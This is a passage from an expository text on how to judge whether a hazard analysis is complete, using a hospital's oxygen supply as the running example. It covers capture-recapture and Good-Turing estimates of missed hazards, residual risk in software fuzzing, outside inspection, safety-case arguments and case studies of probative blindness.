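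A hospital can fix much of the third group with money and planning, and it can improve the second with shorter sessions or a better leader. The first is harder to fix. For example, a standard HAZOP takes one deviation at a time, although accidents often happen only when two things go wrong together, such as an iced vaporiser and an empty reserve. With 140 cells, there are 9,730 possible pairs. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take about 61 eight-hour days and would still leave out every combination of three.

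The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, claims that a well-run HAZOP finds most accident scenarios and nearly all the major ones, and that any accident that later occurs will match a scenario already in the report. Its conditions for this include a competent leader, experts who know the unit, accurate drawings, and a separate study of start-up, shutdown and maintenance. The firm says that 70–80% of major accidents happen during these non-routine operations, and that over 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited failed to cover them properly. In its *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, it estimates that most studies address less than 10% of the hazards of such operations.

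The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery supports this argument. It killed 15 people during a start-up, which the refinery's hazard analysis had not considered. The Danish figures support it too, since a conventional analysis of the operating steps found most of what HAZOP had missed. That analysis took 45 person-hours, far less than most companies would need to recover from one fire.

The claim's weak point is its list of conditions. If an accident wasn't in the report, the consultancy can nearly always find a condition that the study failed to meet, such as a complete understanding of the chemistry. This makes the claim hard to refute and little help to a team that wants to know whether its own knowledge is good enough.

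Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, want a larger change. They grant that HAZOP and FMEA have been successful and are recognized worldwide. But both methods depend on people's ability to imagine failures, and both are repetitive, laborious and hard to apply across different modes of operation. Cameron and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't guarantee completeness and that only a system approach, which covers the people involved as well as the plant, can provide it.

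Cameron and colleagues are right that a team can't expect to find a payment dispute by studying pipes. But a system approach also begins with someone's description of the system. An STPA team that draws the hospital and its supplier may leave out the bank that processes the payments or the company that maintains the supplier's ordering software. Even if the team checks every instruction in its diagram in all four ways, the result will be complete only for what the diagram includes. Leveson's method lets the team list more kinds of hazard, which is a good reason to use it, but Cameron and colleagues claim too much if they mean that any such approach can guarantee completeness.

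Computers can do the enumeration faster, but that doesn't remove the need for judgment. Pasman and Rogers mention an automated HAZOP program whose developers reported that reviewers found only about 10–30% of its scenarios correct and useful. Other developers claim much better results. A hospital team given 1,000 scenarios, 800 of them useless, might overlook the payment dispute even if it was on the list.

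The most practical lesson for the hospital is probably to combine methods, as Taylor and colleagues concluded. The team could spend one day on the 140 cells, a second on what drivers, fitters and nurses do at each step, and an afternoon on a diagram of who has to act for the oxygen to arrive.

### Completeness as its own kind of uncertainty

Nuclear regulators accept that some omissions will remain whatever methods analysts use. NUREG-1855, guidance that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first published in 2009, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in reactor risk assessments. *Parameter uncertainty* concerns the numbers, such as how often a valve sticks. *Model uncertainty* concerns how to represent events, such as how a pump behaves once it overheats. *Completeness uncertainty* concerns contributors to risk that the model leaves out.

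The third kind needs separate treatment because it doesn't show up in the calculated range. Suppose the hospital team puts the yearly chance of an oxygen failure at 2%, with a range of 1% to 3%. The range reflects the team's doubts about valves, regulators and tankers. If the team has left out payment disputes, the true figure could be 4%, and more precise data on valves would only narrow the range around the wrong number.

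The guidance divides completeness uncertainty into omissions the analysts know about and those they don't. Analysts may deliberately leave out earthquakes, periods when the reactor is shut down, or events they consider negligible. They can deal with a known omission by adding the missing item to the model, by showing with a cautious estimate that it couldn't affect the decision, or by limiting the decision to what the model covers.

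Suppose the second oxygen supply is worth buying only if the yearly chance of failure exceeds 2.5%, and the listed causes add up to 2%. If the contract obliges the supplier to keep delivering during a dispute, the team may be able to show that disputes add at most 0.2 percentage points. It can then leave them out, because the total would be at most 2.2%. If disputes could add a full percentage point, the team has to analyse them before making a recommendation.

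None of this works for omissions that nobody has noticed. For those, the nuclear approach relies on safety margins, several independent layers of protection and monitoring the plant for surprises, much like the hospital's portable cylinders and gas-testing instrument. If someone from the finance office is in the room and mentions an unpaid invoice, the team can estimate how much the payment dispute might matter. Otherwise, the patients are protected only by whatever the hospital has installed for other reasons.

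## Estimating the number of hazards nobody has found

A team can't list the hazards it has overlooked, but it can sometimes estimate how many there are. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by netting some, marking them, putting them back and netting again on another day. If most of the second catch is marked, few fish are likely to have escaped both nets. Hazard analysts can use this method, called *capture–recapture*, by comparing lists they made independently.

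### What two lists reveal

Suppose two analysts study the hospital's oxygen supply separately. The first finds 18 hazards and the second finds 16, with 12 on both lists. Six hazards are only on the first list and four only on the second, so together they have found 22.

The second analyst found 12 of the first analyst's 18 hazards, or two thirds. If she was just as good at finding the hazards that the first analyst missed, her 16 hazards should be two thirds of all there are, which makes 24. In general,

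N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of shared entries and N is the estimated total. Here N is 18 × 16 / 12 = 24, so the analysts have missed about two hazards.

The statistician Anne Chao developed an estimator that works for any number of searches. Let S be the number of different hazards found, n the number of analysts, f₁ the number of hazards that exactly one analyst found and f₂ the number that exactly two found. Then

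N = S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

For the hospital's analysts, f₁ = 10 and f₂ = 12, so the estimate is 22 + ½ × 100/24, or about 24.1 hazards. The formula uses the hazards found once because they are the most like those nobody has found. If many hazards were found once and few were found twice, the searches have probably only begun to reach the obscure ones.

Chao offered this figure as a lower bound. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reachable Coverage* that she thought a single best estimate of the total was unreasonable, because a small remaining probability can be divided among any number of very rare kinds. Her formula therefore can't provide the upper limit on undiscovered hazards that a team needs when its search gets harder the more there is left to find.

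### Easy hazards and hard ones

The first formula allows one analyst to be better than the other, but it assumes that each is equally likely to find every hazard. Suppose instead that the oxygen supply has 40 hazards. Twenty are easy, and each analyst has an 80% chance of finding any one of them. The other 20 are hard, with a chance of 5%. On average, an analyst finds 16 easy hazards and one hard one, or 17 in all. The lists share 20 × 0.8² = 12.8 easy hazards and 20 × 0.05² = 0.05 hard ones, or 12.85 in all. The estimate is then

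17 × 17 / 12.85 ≈ 22.5

The analysts have found about 21 of the 40 hazards that exist. The formula suggests that they have missed only one or two, but they have missed about 19. They agree so well because both found the easy hazards, and their agreement provides almost no information about the hard ones.

Shared training has the same effect. If both analysts learned to study pipes and valves, they will easily find hazards in the pipes but struggle to find those in the supplier's contract. If two colleagues think so alike that they write identical lists of 16 hazards, the estimated total is 16, with no omissions.

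This weakens the comparison reported by the process-safety consultancy whose two teams each missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. If the teams' omissions were independent, both would have missed only 5% of 5%, or one major scenario in 400. But equally expert teams using the same method probably tend to miss the same scenarios, so the share that both missed could be much higher.

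The estimate can also be too high. Suppose one analyst specialises in equipment and the other in paperwork, and their lists of 18 and 16 hazards share only four entries. Together they have found 30 hazards, and the formula gives a total of 72. But the overlap may be low because they have different specialities, not because many hazards remain unfound. A hospital that wants to find as many hazards as possible should choose people who think differently, but their lists will be less useful for estimating how many remain.

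Adding analysts helps with the hard hazards. If six people search for the 40 hazards, they will find about 25 on average, and putting the average counts into Chao's formula gives a total of about 35. That is much closer to 40, but the estimate depends on very few hazards. If 25 hazards are found, five of them by only one analyst, the estimate is 35 if exactly two analysts found one of the others and 30 if exactly two analysts found each of two others.

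### Different totals that fit the same lists

The team can't tell from two lists which situation it is in. We would expect two lists of 17 with about 13 shared entries from the 40 hazards just described, but also from 22 or 23 hazards if each analyst had a 76% chance of finding each one.

More searches don't fully remove the problem. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable assumptions about how the chances of detection vary can predict almost identical data from populations of very different sizes. A follow-up, Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, works through an example with five rounds of trapping. It compares two bell-shaped or skewed curves that statisticians commonly use for such chances, the logit-normal and the beta.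 For every 100 animals caught at least once, they predict:

| Times caught | Logit-normal | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| Twice | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Three times | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| Four times | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Five times | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Never | 83 | 156 |

A researcher who can see only the observable rows would need an enormous sample to tell the two columns apart. Yet one column implies a population of 183 and the other implies 256.

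The problem also arises when no animal is nearly impossible to catch. In another of Link's examples, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point in six rounds. Two different patterns of capture chances predict exactly the same data, but one implies 22 unseen animals for every 100 seen and the other implies 15.

Other statisticians replied that the analyst can work out the total after choosing a type of curve. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, in *On identifiability in capture-recapture models*, proved this for several common types. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, recounts Link's answer that the ambiguity arises between types. Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, argue that fuller use of the likelihood (the probability of the data under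 each possible total) avoids the problem.

Link's answer is the important one for a hospital. The curve has to describe hazards that nobody has found, so the team has no independent reason to prefer one curve to the other. The hospital may also face hazards that none of its analysts would ever think of. In the experiment with eight HAZOP teams, no team discussed corrosion, so comparing their worksheets could not have revealed the omission.

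### Tests on documents with known errors

Software engineers have tested capture–recapture on inspections, in which several people read a document separately and mark its errors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that Eick and colleagues were the first to use it this way, in the early 1990s. Eick's team didn't know how many errors their design documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did. This agreement is weak support for the method, because an error that every inspector overlooked would be missing from both the estimates and the inspectors' judgments.

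Briand and colleagues used eight versions of requirements documents with known errors, which professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had read. The documents were for systems such as satellite ground software and a cash machine. Each version contained 15 to 29 errors that people had made while writing the originals and the experimenters had put back. Six to eight people read each version. The researchers formed every possible group of two or more readers and compared each group's estimate with the known total.

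The estimates were usually too low. With two readers, three standard estimators had median errors of −36%, −45% and −52%. With three readers, the same estimators were 28% to 34% too low. Chao's estimators were more accurate on average but occasionally far too high, and the largest overestimate was 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues concluded that no method was accurate enough with fewer than four readers.

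For four or more experienced readers, they recommend the *jackknife*, which allows for some errors being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it counts how many errors would have been missed without each reader in turn, and uses the average to estimate how many more errors additional readers would find. In the hospital, leaving out the first analyst loses six hazards and leaving out the second loses four. The average is five, so the estimated total is 27. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that most evaluations favoured the jackknife, but that the field needed more experience of using it in practice.

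The estimator with the −45% error is closely related to the formula that gave the hospital 24 hazards. If the hospital's estimate were too low by the same proportion, the true total would be about 43, and the analysts would have missed 21 hazards instead of two. Briand and colleagues tried correcting estimates this way, using the typical error from seven documents to adjust the estimates for the eighth. The corrected estimates looked good on average, but they were still too low where the original had been much too low, and too high where the original had been nearly right. The correction also made the estimates more erratic.

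The known totals could also be too low. Engineers had discovered some of the errors later in development, so an error that nobody ever noticed would not have been counted. If there were any such errors, the estimates fell even further short than the results suggest.

Results from other documents were mixed. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found that estimates were too low when the usual assumptions failed, and proposed a correction based on experience. Runeson and Wohlin later tested code inspections in which the readers had found nearly every error, and one standard estimator consistently overestimated the total. Padberg's 2002 presentation, *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, called the existing estimates "far too unreliable".

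One result should make us hesitate to replace people's judgment with a formula. Briand and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which engineers estimated what share of the defects their own inspection had caught, and the median error in their estimates was zero. The engineers did much better than the students and mechanics did with the fault tree. Engineers who inspect many similar documents may learn how many defects to expect, while a hospital team may study its oxygen supply only once. The median error can also be zero when individual estimates are much too high or too low.

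### The chance that the next event is new

The chair may care less about how many hazards are missing than about how likely they are to cause trouble. *Missing mass* is the total probability of all the kinds of event that nobody has yet observed. I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked together as codebreakers during the Second World War, found a simple way to estimate it:

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

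Suppose the hospital has a log of 200 oxygen incidents, and six kinds of incident appear in it only once. Imagine that each of the 200 incidents in turn had come last. An incident would then have been the first of its kind only if its kind appears once in the log, which is true of six incidents. So the next incident has about a 6/200, or 3%, chance of being a kind the hospital has never seen.

The chair needs to be careful about what she counts as an observation. Common failures appear more often than rare ones in an incident log, but how often a hazard comes up in a meeting depends on how easily people think of it. If she applies the formula to suggestions from meetings, she will estimate the chance that the next suggestion is new, which may have little to do with the chance that the next failure is missing from the list.

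The formula can still be useful for meetings. When 12 Seagate executives listed objectives for their software business, three objectives each appeared on only one executive's list. A thirteenth similar executive would therefore add about 3/12, or 0.25, new objectives on average, which might still be worth another interview.

The same approach could estimate ξ, which in Halpern and colleagues' model is the chance that an action leads to something unforeseen. If hospitals had recorded 100 changes of oxygen equipment, and four kinds of problem had each occurred after only one change, the chance that the next change would cause a new kind of problem would be at most about 4%. This works only if the next change resembles the earlier ones, so the estimate would be unreliable for the first oxygen generator.

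A team with no finds at all can still calculate an upper bound on p, the chance that a session produces a find, if the sessions are independent and p stays the same. The chance that n sessions in a row produce nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n and n is large. A larger p would make such a run even less likely, so with 95% confidence p is no more than about 3/n. The bound is roughly 10% after 30 empty sessions and 1% after 300.

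These limits are discouraging for a hazard team. After three days without a decisive find, the exact calculation rules out only daily chances above 63%. The hospital's break-even chance was 2%, and the team would need 149 days without a decisive find to show with 95% confidence that the chance is lower. At £2,000 a day, that would cost £298,000, about three times what a decisive find would save. The calculation also requires the sessions to be independent, but daily meetings of the same people over the same drawing are not.

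### Small probabilities and large losses

A missing mass of 3% could come from a single kind of incident with a 3% chance or from 300 kinds with a 0.01% chance each. The number of kinds matters when planning further searches, because the single kind will probably appear soon, while most of the 300 will not.

Neither the number nor the probability measures how much harm the unseen incidents would do. Suppose the kinds of incident already in the hospital's log account for 97% of future incidents and cost £1,000 on average, and that the other 3% includes one kind that accounts for 0.1% of future incidents and would cost £5 million. The known kinds then contribute £970 to the expected loss per incident and that one unseen kind contributes £5,000, so most of the expected loss comes from something the hospital has not seen.

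A hospital that stopped looking for hazards once its missing mass fell below 1% could still be exposed to that loss, because an undiscovered hazard with a 0.1% chance would be below the limit.

### Estimates from millions of software tests

Automated software testing should suit these methods much better than meetings do. In *fuzzing*, a computer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. In *STADS* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme proposed treating this like an ecologist's search for species. Each piece of code that an input reaches counts as a species, and the tester estimates the chance that the next input will reach something new. In his example, a day of fuzzing has found no crashes, but the latest new path through the program appeared only seconds ago, so the tester can't tell whether to stop. After 100 hours, one simple estimate put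 the chance of a new path at about 2 in 100 million, which means finding one would take about 50 million more inputs on average.

An input that reveals a new bug also counts as a new discovery, so the chance of a new discovery is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new bug. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests that certifiers could set a limit on this remaining risk. The guarantee would not cover attackers with more resources or better tools than the tester had, and these may be the attackers a customer fears most.

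Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested the Good–Turing estimate on eight widely used programs. They first ran each program 20 times with *blackbox* fuzzing, which generates inputs without learning from earlier ones. The estimate was usually too high because one input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code, and each counts as seen once. In their illustration, the hundredth input enters a long, unvisited part of a program, and the number of pieces seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives an estimate of 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

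Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code seen only once. The illustration has three such inputs, so the estimate is 3%. A hazard team could do something similar. If the tanker driver mentions the delivery hose and the team immediately writes down ten related hazards, it should count one discovery instead of ten.

For the database program SQLite, a tester who wanted to stop once the chance of reaching new code fell to one in 1,000 should have stopped after about six minutes. She would have stopped after almost six hours using the Good–Turing estimate, and after seven minutes using the new one. Both estimates still greatly overstated the chance of finding a bug, since most newly reached code contains none. For blackbox fuzzing, the errors therefore tend to waste computer time rather than create false confidence.

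In *greybox* fuzzing, the error goes the other way, and the usual estimate is too low. A greybox fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and varies it, so it gets better at reaching the code nearby. The estimate relies on past inputs, which came from a less effective search than the one now running. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier work showing that existing methods significantly underestimated the risk of undiscovered bugs in such campaigns. Lee and Böhme's version for greybox fuzzing reduced the error. People searching for hazards resemble greybox fuzzers because they follow up what they find. If a team has just learned about the hose, an estimate based on last week's record will understate its chance of finding a new hazard tomorrow.

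Estimating the total amount of code that a fuzzer can reach has proved harder. Liyanage and colleagues found that seven estimators all predicted maximums that the fuzzers went on to exceed. Researchers have since proposed waiting until the number of items seen once equals the number seen twice. If all items are equally easy to find, the number still missing at that point is provably no larger than the number seen once. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) have published a plan to test this rule on real and artificial programs, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, but have not published results.

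The rule would be unsafe for a small hazard search. In the example with 20 easy and 20 hard hazards, two analysts find about 8 hazards once and 13 twice, so they have passed the point where the two counts are equal. The rule would imply that at most 8 hazards are missing, when about 19 are.

### When the finds dry up

Many searchers stop when new finds become rare, without using a formula. Researchers who conduct interviews call this point *saturation*. In 2006 Greg Guest and two colleagues re-examined 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria to see how many were needed to reach it. The first 12 interviews covered about 90% of the topics that came up in all 30 interviews from Ghana. This supports stopping early when similar people answer similar questions, but it can't show what the women would have said if the interviewers had asked about something else.

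Researchers can also reach saturation in the number of topics before they understand them. In a 2017 study of 25 interviews, Monique Hennink and colleagues had identified the range of topics after nine interviews, but needed between 16 and 24 to understand what the topics meant to people. A hazard team may likewise list "low pressure" long before it knows everything that can cause it.

A flattening curve is poor evidence by itself that little remains to be found. Liyanage and colleagues examined week-long fuzzing campaigns on 32 programs. The amount of code reached always seems to level off when plotted against ordinary time, but on a logarithmic time scale they found no sign of a ceiling for 31 of the programs. For most of these, each tenfold increase in time reached about the same amount of new code.

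If a hazard search behaved this way and found ten hazards between day 1 and day 10, it would find ten more by day 100 and another ten by day 1,000. Around day 100, the team would be finding about one hazard every three weeks and would probably think it was nearly finished. Stopping then might be reasonable because the next ten hazards would take 900 days to find, but the team would be wrong to conclude that few remained.

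People who screen scientific literature can check more directly, because they can sample the papers they haven't read. In 2020 Max Callaghan and Finn Müller-Hansen proposed that reviewers who use software to put the most promising papers first should test a random sample of the rest before they stop. Random draws are independent, unlike repeated meetings, so the 3/n bound applies. If 5,000 papers remain and a sample of 300 contains nothing relevant, the bound puts the relevant share at no more than about 1%, or 50 papers.

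A hospital team can check its list of hazards against incident reports from other hospitals that it did not use in making the list. This is the closest substitute for sampling hazards that nobody has thought of, which is impossible. If the team draws 60 reports at random and every incident is already on its list, it can be 95% confident that the list is missing no more than about 5% of the incidents in the collection. But 60 reports would probably not include a disaster that happens once in 10,000 incidents.

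## What an outside evaluator can check

Suppose the hospital team gives its list of 22 hazards to an outside inspector and claims that nothing important is missing. She can refute the claim with a single example, such as a driver filling the tank with the wrong gas, but she can't prove it however long she looks, because there may be an important hazard that she hasn't thought of either.

A check that finds no gap is still some evidence that the team's list is complete, but it should reassure the evaluator only to the extent that the check was likely to find a gap if there was one. The same applies to a week in which the team's own search finds no new risks.

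### What the inspector knows that the team doesn't

The inspector knows less about the building than the team does, but she has seen other hospitals' studies and knows what they tend to leave out. In the experiment by Mukharror and colleagues, eight HAZOP teams could have identified 18 combinations of accident type and cause, but every team missed the same 8 of these. A ninth team with similar training would probably have missed most of them too, but an evaluator with a record of common omissions might not have.

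Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, suggests why teams share such gaps. Companies choose people who know the plant, and these people are good at finding its particular problems. But they may know little about unusual ways a plant can fail, and they tend to dismiss events outside their experience as not credible.

The safety consultant Turner (2019), in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, notes that teams often record only the hazards they find credible. An inspector who reads only the finished record can't tell whether the team rejected a missing hazard, such as the wrong gas, or never thought of it. She should ask which hazards the team rejected and why, since "it has never happened here" is a poor reason to reject a rare disaster.

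### A fresh list

The inspector can write her own list of hazards before she reads the team's. If she reads theirs first, she will probably think about the same parts of the system they did, just as the students who saw sample objectives missed more of the objectives that weren't in the sample.

She may also trust work that others have already approved. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes the safety assessment of the Boeing 787's batteries. The battery maker assumed that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others. The supplier that designed the battery system relied on this assumption, and Boeing relied on the supplier's analysis. Reviewers at Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration then read the assessment and missed the problem. In January 2013, short circuits spread from cell to cell in two aircraft.

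Suppose the inspector spends a day with the hospital's drawings and lists 15 hazards, 11 of which are on the team's sheet. She asks the team about the other four. One involves a valve the hospital doesn't have, one falls under an existing entry, and the team had considered and rejected another. The fourth, a payment dispute with the supplier, is a real omission.

This check is useful because different analysts usually find different risks. Between 1988 and 1990, eleven teams analysed the same chemical plant for Europe's Joint Research Centre. Rae and Alexander cite the exercise as evidence that results vary greatly with who does the analysis. But if the inspector trained with the team's engineers, her list may match theirs because they all tend to miss the same risks. That would also make a capture–recapture estimate unreliable.

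### Planted hazards

The inspector can also test the team by planting hazards for it to find, a method software engineers call error seeding. She can alter the team's copies of the documents, but she shouldn't tamper with the oxygen supply itself. For example, she could delete a relief valve from the drawing of a stretch of pipe where trapped liquid oxygen might warm up and burst the pipe, or add a clause to the contract that lets the supplier suspend deliveries.

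Suppose an outside evaluator plants ten hazards, and the team finds eight of them along with 22 real ones. If the team is equally good at finding real hazards, the 22 are 80% of all the real hazards. The total is then 22 / 0.8 = 27.5, so the team has missed five or six.

A test with ten planted hazards gives only a rough estimate of a team's success rate. If a team finds eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 44% to 97%, which corresponds to between 23 and 50 real hazards.

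The estimate also requires the planted hazards to be as hard to find as the real ones. They are probably easier, because the inspector can plant only what she can imagine, and only in the material she gives the team. If the team finds 80% of the planted hazards but only half of the real ones, there are 44 real hazards and the team has missed 22. She could use hazards that other hospitals discovered only after an accident, but those may be unusually hard to find, which would make the estimate too high. A team that knows about the test may also look for suspicious changes to the drawings instead of thinking about oxygen.

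### Scope and assumptions

Every study leaves some things out on purpose. Baybutt mentions American chemical plants, where the law requires studies to cover fires, explosions and toxic releases, so a team may exclude falls from ladders. This causes no trouble if another study covers them. The inspector can ask who is responsible for each excluded hazard.

Hazards can also fall between two studies. If the oxygen team stops at the wall outlet and another team starts at the ventilator, neither may consider the hose between them. Turner recommends *scope stitching*, in which each team considers how failures on either side of the boundary could affect the other side, so that the two studies overlap there. The inspector can check that both teams did this.

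She also needs to check that the assumptions are still true. In 2009 the Australian government began paying for home insulation, and four installers died within about a year. Rae and Alexander describe the programme's risk assessment, which assumed that a few large contractors would manage the work and train the installers. The government then decided to pay householders, who could hire small firms, but nobody updated the list of risks. A reviewer could have found the mismatch by comparing two documents.

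This works for assumptions that someone wrote down. The hospital team may never have written "the pipe contains oxygen" because it seemed too obvious.

### Who took part and why they stopped

An outside evaluator can find a gap in a risk assessment by checking who attended the meetings, even before reading the list of hazards. No electricians took part in the Australian programme's consultation meetings, and two of the four installers who died were electrocuted while fixing reflective foil with metal staples. The outside risk consultants later said that they had only run the process and that the government department was supposed to identify the risks. The department's staff said that they weren't experts and had hired the consultants for their expertise.

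Team leaders' experience accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how many scenarios Mukharror's eight teams found, but eight teams are too few to make that figure reliable.

The inspector should also ask what ended the search. Baybutt warns that a team that has just discovered a serious hazard may feel it has done its job and move to the next part of the plant. If the worksheet shows a long discussion of one dramatic hazard followed by several empty rows, she can ask the team to return to those rows. She can also look for signs of deadline pressure. In Australia, officials treated the programme's starting date of 1 July 2009 as fixed, so they had little reason to welcome a risk that would delay it.

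A team can pass this check and still have a poor list. Even with an independent 1% chance of overlooking something in each of the 140 cells in the earlier HAZOP grid, the team would have about a 75% chance of missing something overall.

### How a safety case deals with completeness

In many industries, the evaluator receives a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) describes a typical argument that a system is safe because its makers have eliminated each specific hazard. This leaves open whether they identified all the hazards.

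Assurance 2.0, a method for writing such cases, makes the answer a separate claim. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain that anyone who divides a claim into parts must also support a *side claim* that no other parts need considering. The hospital's main claim might be that its oxygen supply is safe enough. It would support this with 22 claims, one for each hazard it says is under control, and a side claim that these are all the hazards that matter.

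The side claim can account for most of the uncertainty. By default, Bloomfield and colleagues calculate the doubt about a claim by adding up the doubts about everything that supports it. Suppose the inspector has 0.1% doubt about each of the 22 hazards and 10% doubt about the side claim. Her total doubt is 12.2%. If the hospital halved the doubt about every listed hazard, the total would fall only to 11.1%.

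The basis for the side claim can be hard to find. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) objects that some arguments cite large packages of analysis as a single piece of evidence, and that readers can't always trace the assumptions. The inspector may find only a box marked "see HAZOP report".

### Recorded doubts and eliminative argument

In Assurance 2.0, anyone who doubts part of a case can attach a *defeater*, a claim that something is wrong with that part. The inspector might attach "nobody has considered the supplier" to the side claim. The software then marks the side claim and every claim that depends on it, including the main one, as unsupported until somebody addresses the doubt.

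If the contract obliges the supplier to deliver during a dispute, the team can refute the defeater and keep it as a note for later readers. If it doesn't, the team has to either change the case, and perhaps the oxygen supply, or openly accept the problem as a remaining risk, if it can show that the risk is small enough.

Some engineers build the whole case as an *eliminative argument*, in which they look for every reason why a claim might be false and try to refute each one. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* sorts these reasons into three kinds. The inspector might produce a counterexample to the claim, question the evidence (the drawing may be out of date), or accept the evidence and deny that the conclusion follows from it.

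Goodenough and colleagues use the keypad of a medical device as an example. Its designers identify three ways it could cause mistakes: a user may press two keys at once, a user may misread a label, or one press may register twice. The designers then have to show that each is unlikely. The conclusion that the keypad is safe still depends on the rule that a keypad is safe once its designers have dealt with every *identified* error, so Goodenough and colleagues add the doubt that the designers may have missed some errors.

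Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by counting the doubts an engineer has removed. If the engineer has removed four of six, confidence is "4 out of 6", which is not a probability. This score can favour a lazy team. A team that thinks of three doubts and removes them all scores 3 out of 3, while a team that thinks of 20 and removes 18 scores 18 out of 20. Goodenough and colleagues care more about the number of doubts that remain, but the lazy team does better on that measure too, because it has none left and the other team has two.

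An eliminative argument can therefore be incomplete, just as a hazard list can. Refuting every listed reason why the oxygen supply might be unsafe establishes its safety only if the list is complete. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise more doubts, and say that in practice engineers stop when no further doubts seem credible. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise write that hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect", and leave the systematic search for defeaters to a separate document. The method is good at preventing people from forgetting or burying a doubt, but someone has to think of the doubt first.

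### Checks that could not have found the problem

Rae and Alexander use the term *probative blindness* for a safety activity that gives people more confidence than is justified by its ability to reveal real problems. The 787's battery maker, for example, scanned every battery for debris and wrinkles inside the cells and rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show either defect. When they took apart batteries that had been in service, they found many defects.

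A long analysis can be equally uninformative. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, analysts had written a 472-page risk assessment of the control system for its blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency. The device failed because the drill pipe had buckled and was hard to cut, a possibility the assessment had not considered.

Sometimes a test reveals the problem and people explain it away. The rig's crew tested the cement seal by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. If the pressure then rose, the seal was leaking, and it rose repeatedly. The crew decided that a "bladder effect" was squeezing the pipe, took a reading from a different pipe and declared the test a success.

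Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that encourage this, including a strong prior belief that the system is safe, more interest in compliance than in safety, and a lack of time or money to fix any problems found. They studied only four cases, all chosen because an accident or serious incident had occurred, so they offer these conditions as cautious hypotheses. They also think many, perhaps most, organisations that work with dangerous systems have the same conditions, so finding them at the hospital would not show that its study was worthless.

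They identify probative blindness partly by unchanged beliefs, which makes it hard to recognise without an accident. A thorough study of a safe oxygen supply would also leave everyone believing it was safe. The inspector can get around this by asking, before the study starts, what result would make the hospital change its plans. If the hospital has already signed the contract for a second supply and spent the budget, there may be no such result. She can ask the same question about her own checks.

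### Scoring studies by their completeness

Mukharror and colleagues propose that companies and regulators judge a HAZOP by its *scenario completeness*, the number of valid scenarios a team found divided by the number on an expert list. This measure is better than counting rows or hours because a team can't raise its score by splitting entries. A regulator could also use the score to compare teams that studied the same equipment.

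The score can't reveal hazards that the experts left out. They started from an American Petroleum Institute standard with 29 kinds of deviation for pressure vessels and judged that 11 did not apply to this vessel, including fire and impact damage. A team that worried about a vehicle hitting the vessel would have earned no credit for that. Every cause on the final list involves a valve, pump, strainer, controller or similar part, so a team could score 100% without considering the company that maintains those parts.

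Like any count of hazards, the score gives a trivial scenario the same weight as a deadly one. If teams know which standard the experts will use, they can copy its headings into their worksheets and score well without thinking any harder.

A related measure uses a more objective total, the safeguards shown on the plant drawings. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compared these with the safeguards listed in the worksheets of 16 HAZOP studies. Mukharror and colleagues reported that the share listed ranged from about 12% to 83%. An inspector can do this count without a panel of experts. It would show that a team had overlooked an existing alarm, but not that the plant needs an alarm nobody has installed.

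### Who gains from stopping

The people who write a hazard list usually gain by finishing it, because they can return to their ordinary work and avoid telling a manager that the project will be late. Rae and Alexander describe how engineers studied a foam strike from the 2003 launch of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its return. Some engineers later said they had feared ridicule if they pressed their concerns. Managers expected them to prove that the strike was dangerous, but they had too little information to do so.

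An inspector may have the opposite incentive. People will blame her if she approves the hospital's list and patients die, but the hospital pays the £2,000 if she asks for another day of searching. She might demand the extra day even when it has only a 0.1% chance of finding something decisive, and so is worth £100 on the earlier figures. An inspector whom the hospital chooses and pays may approve too soon, because she hopes the hospital will hire her again.

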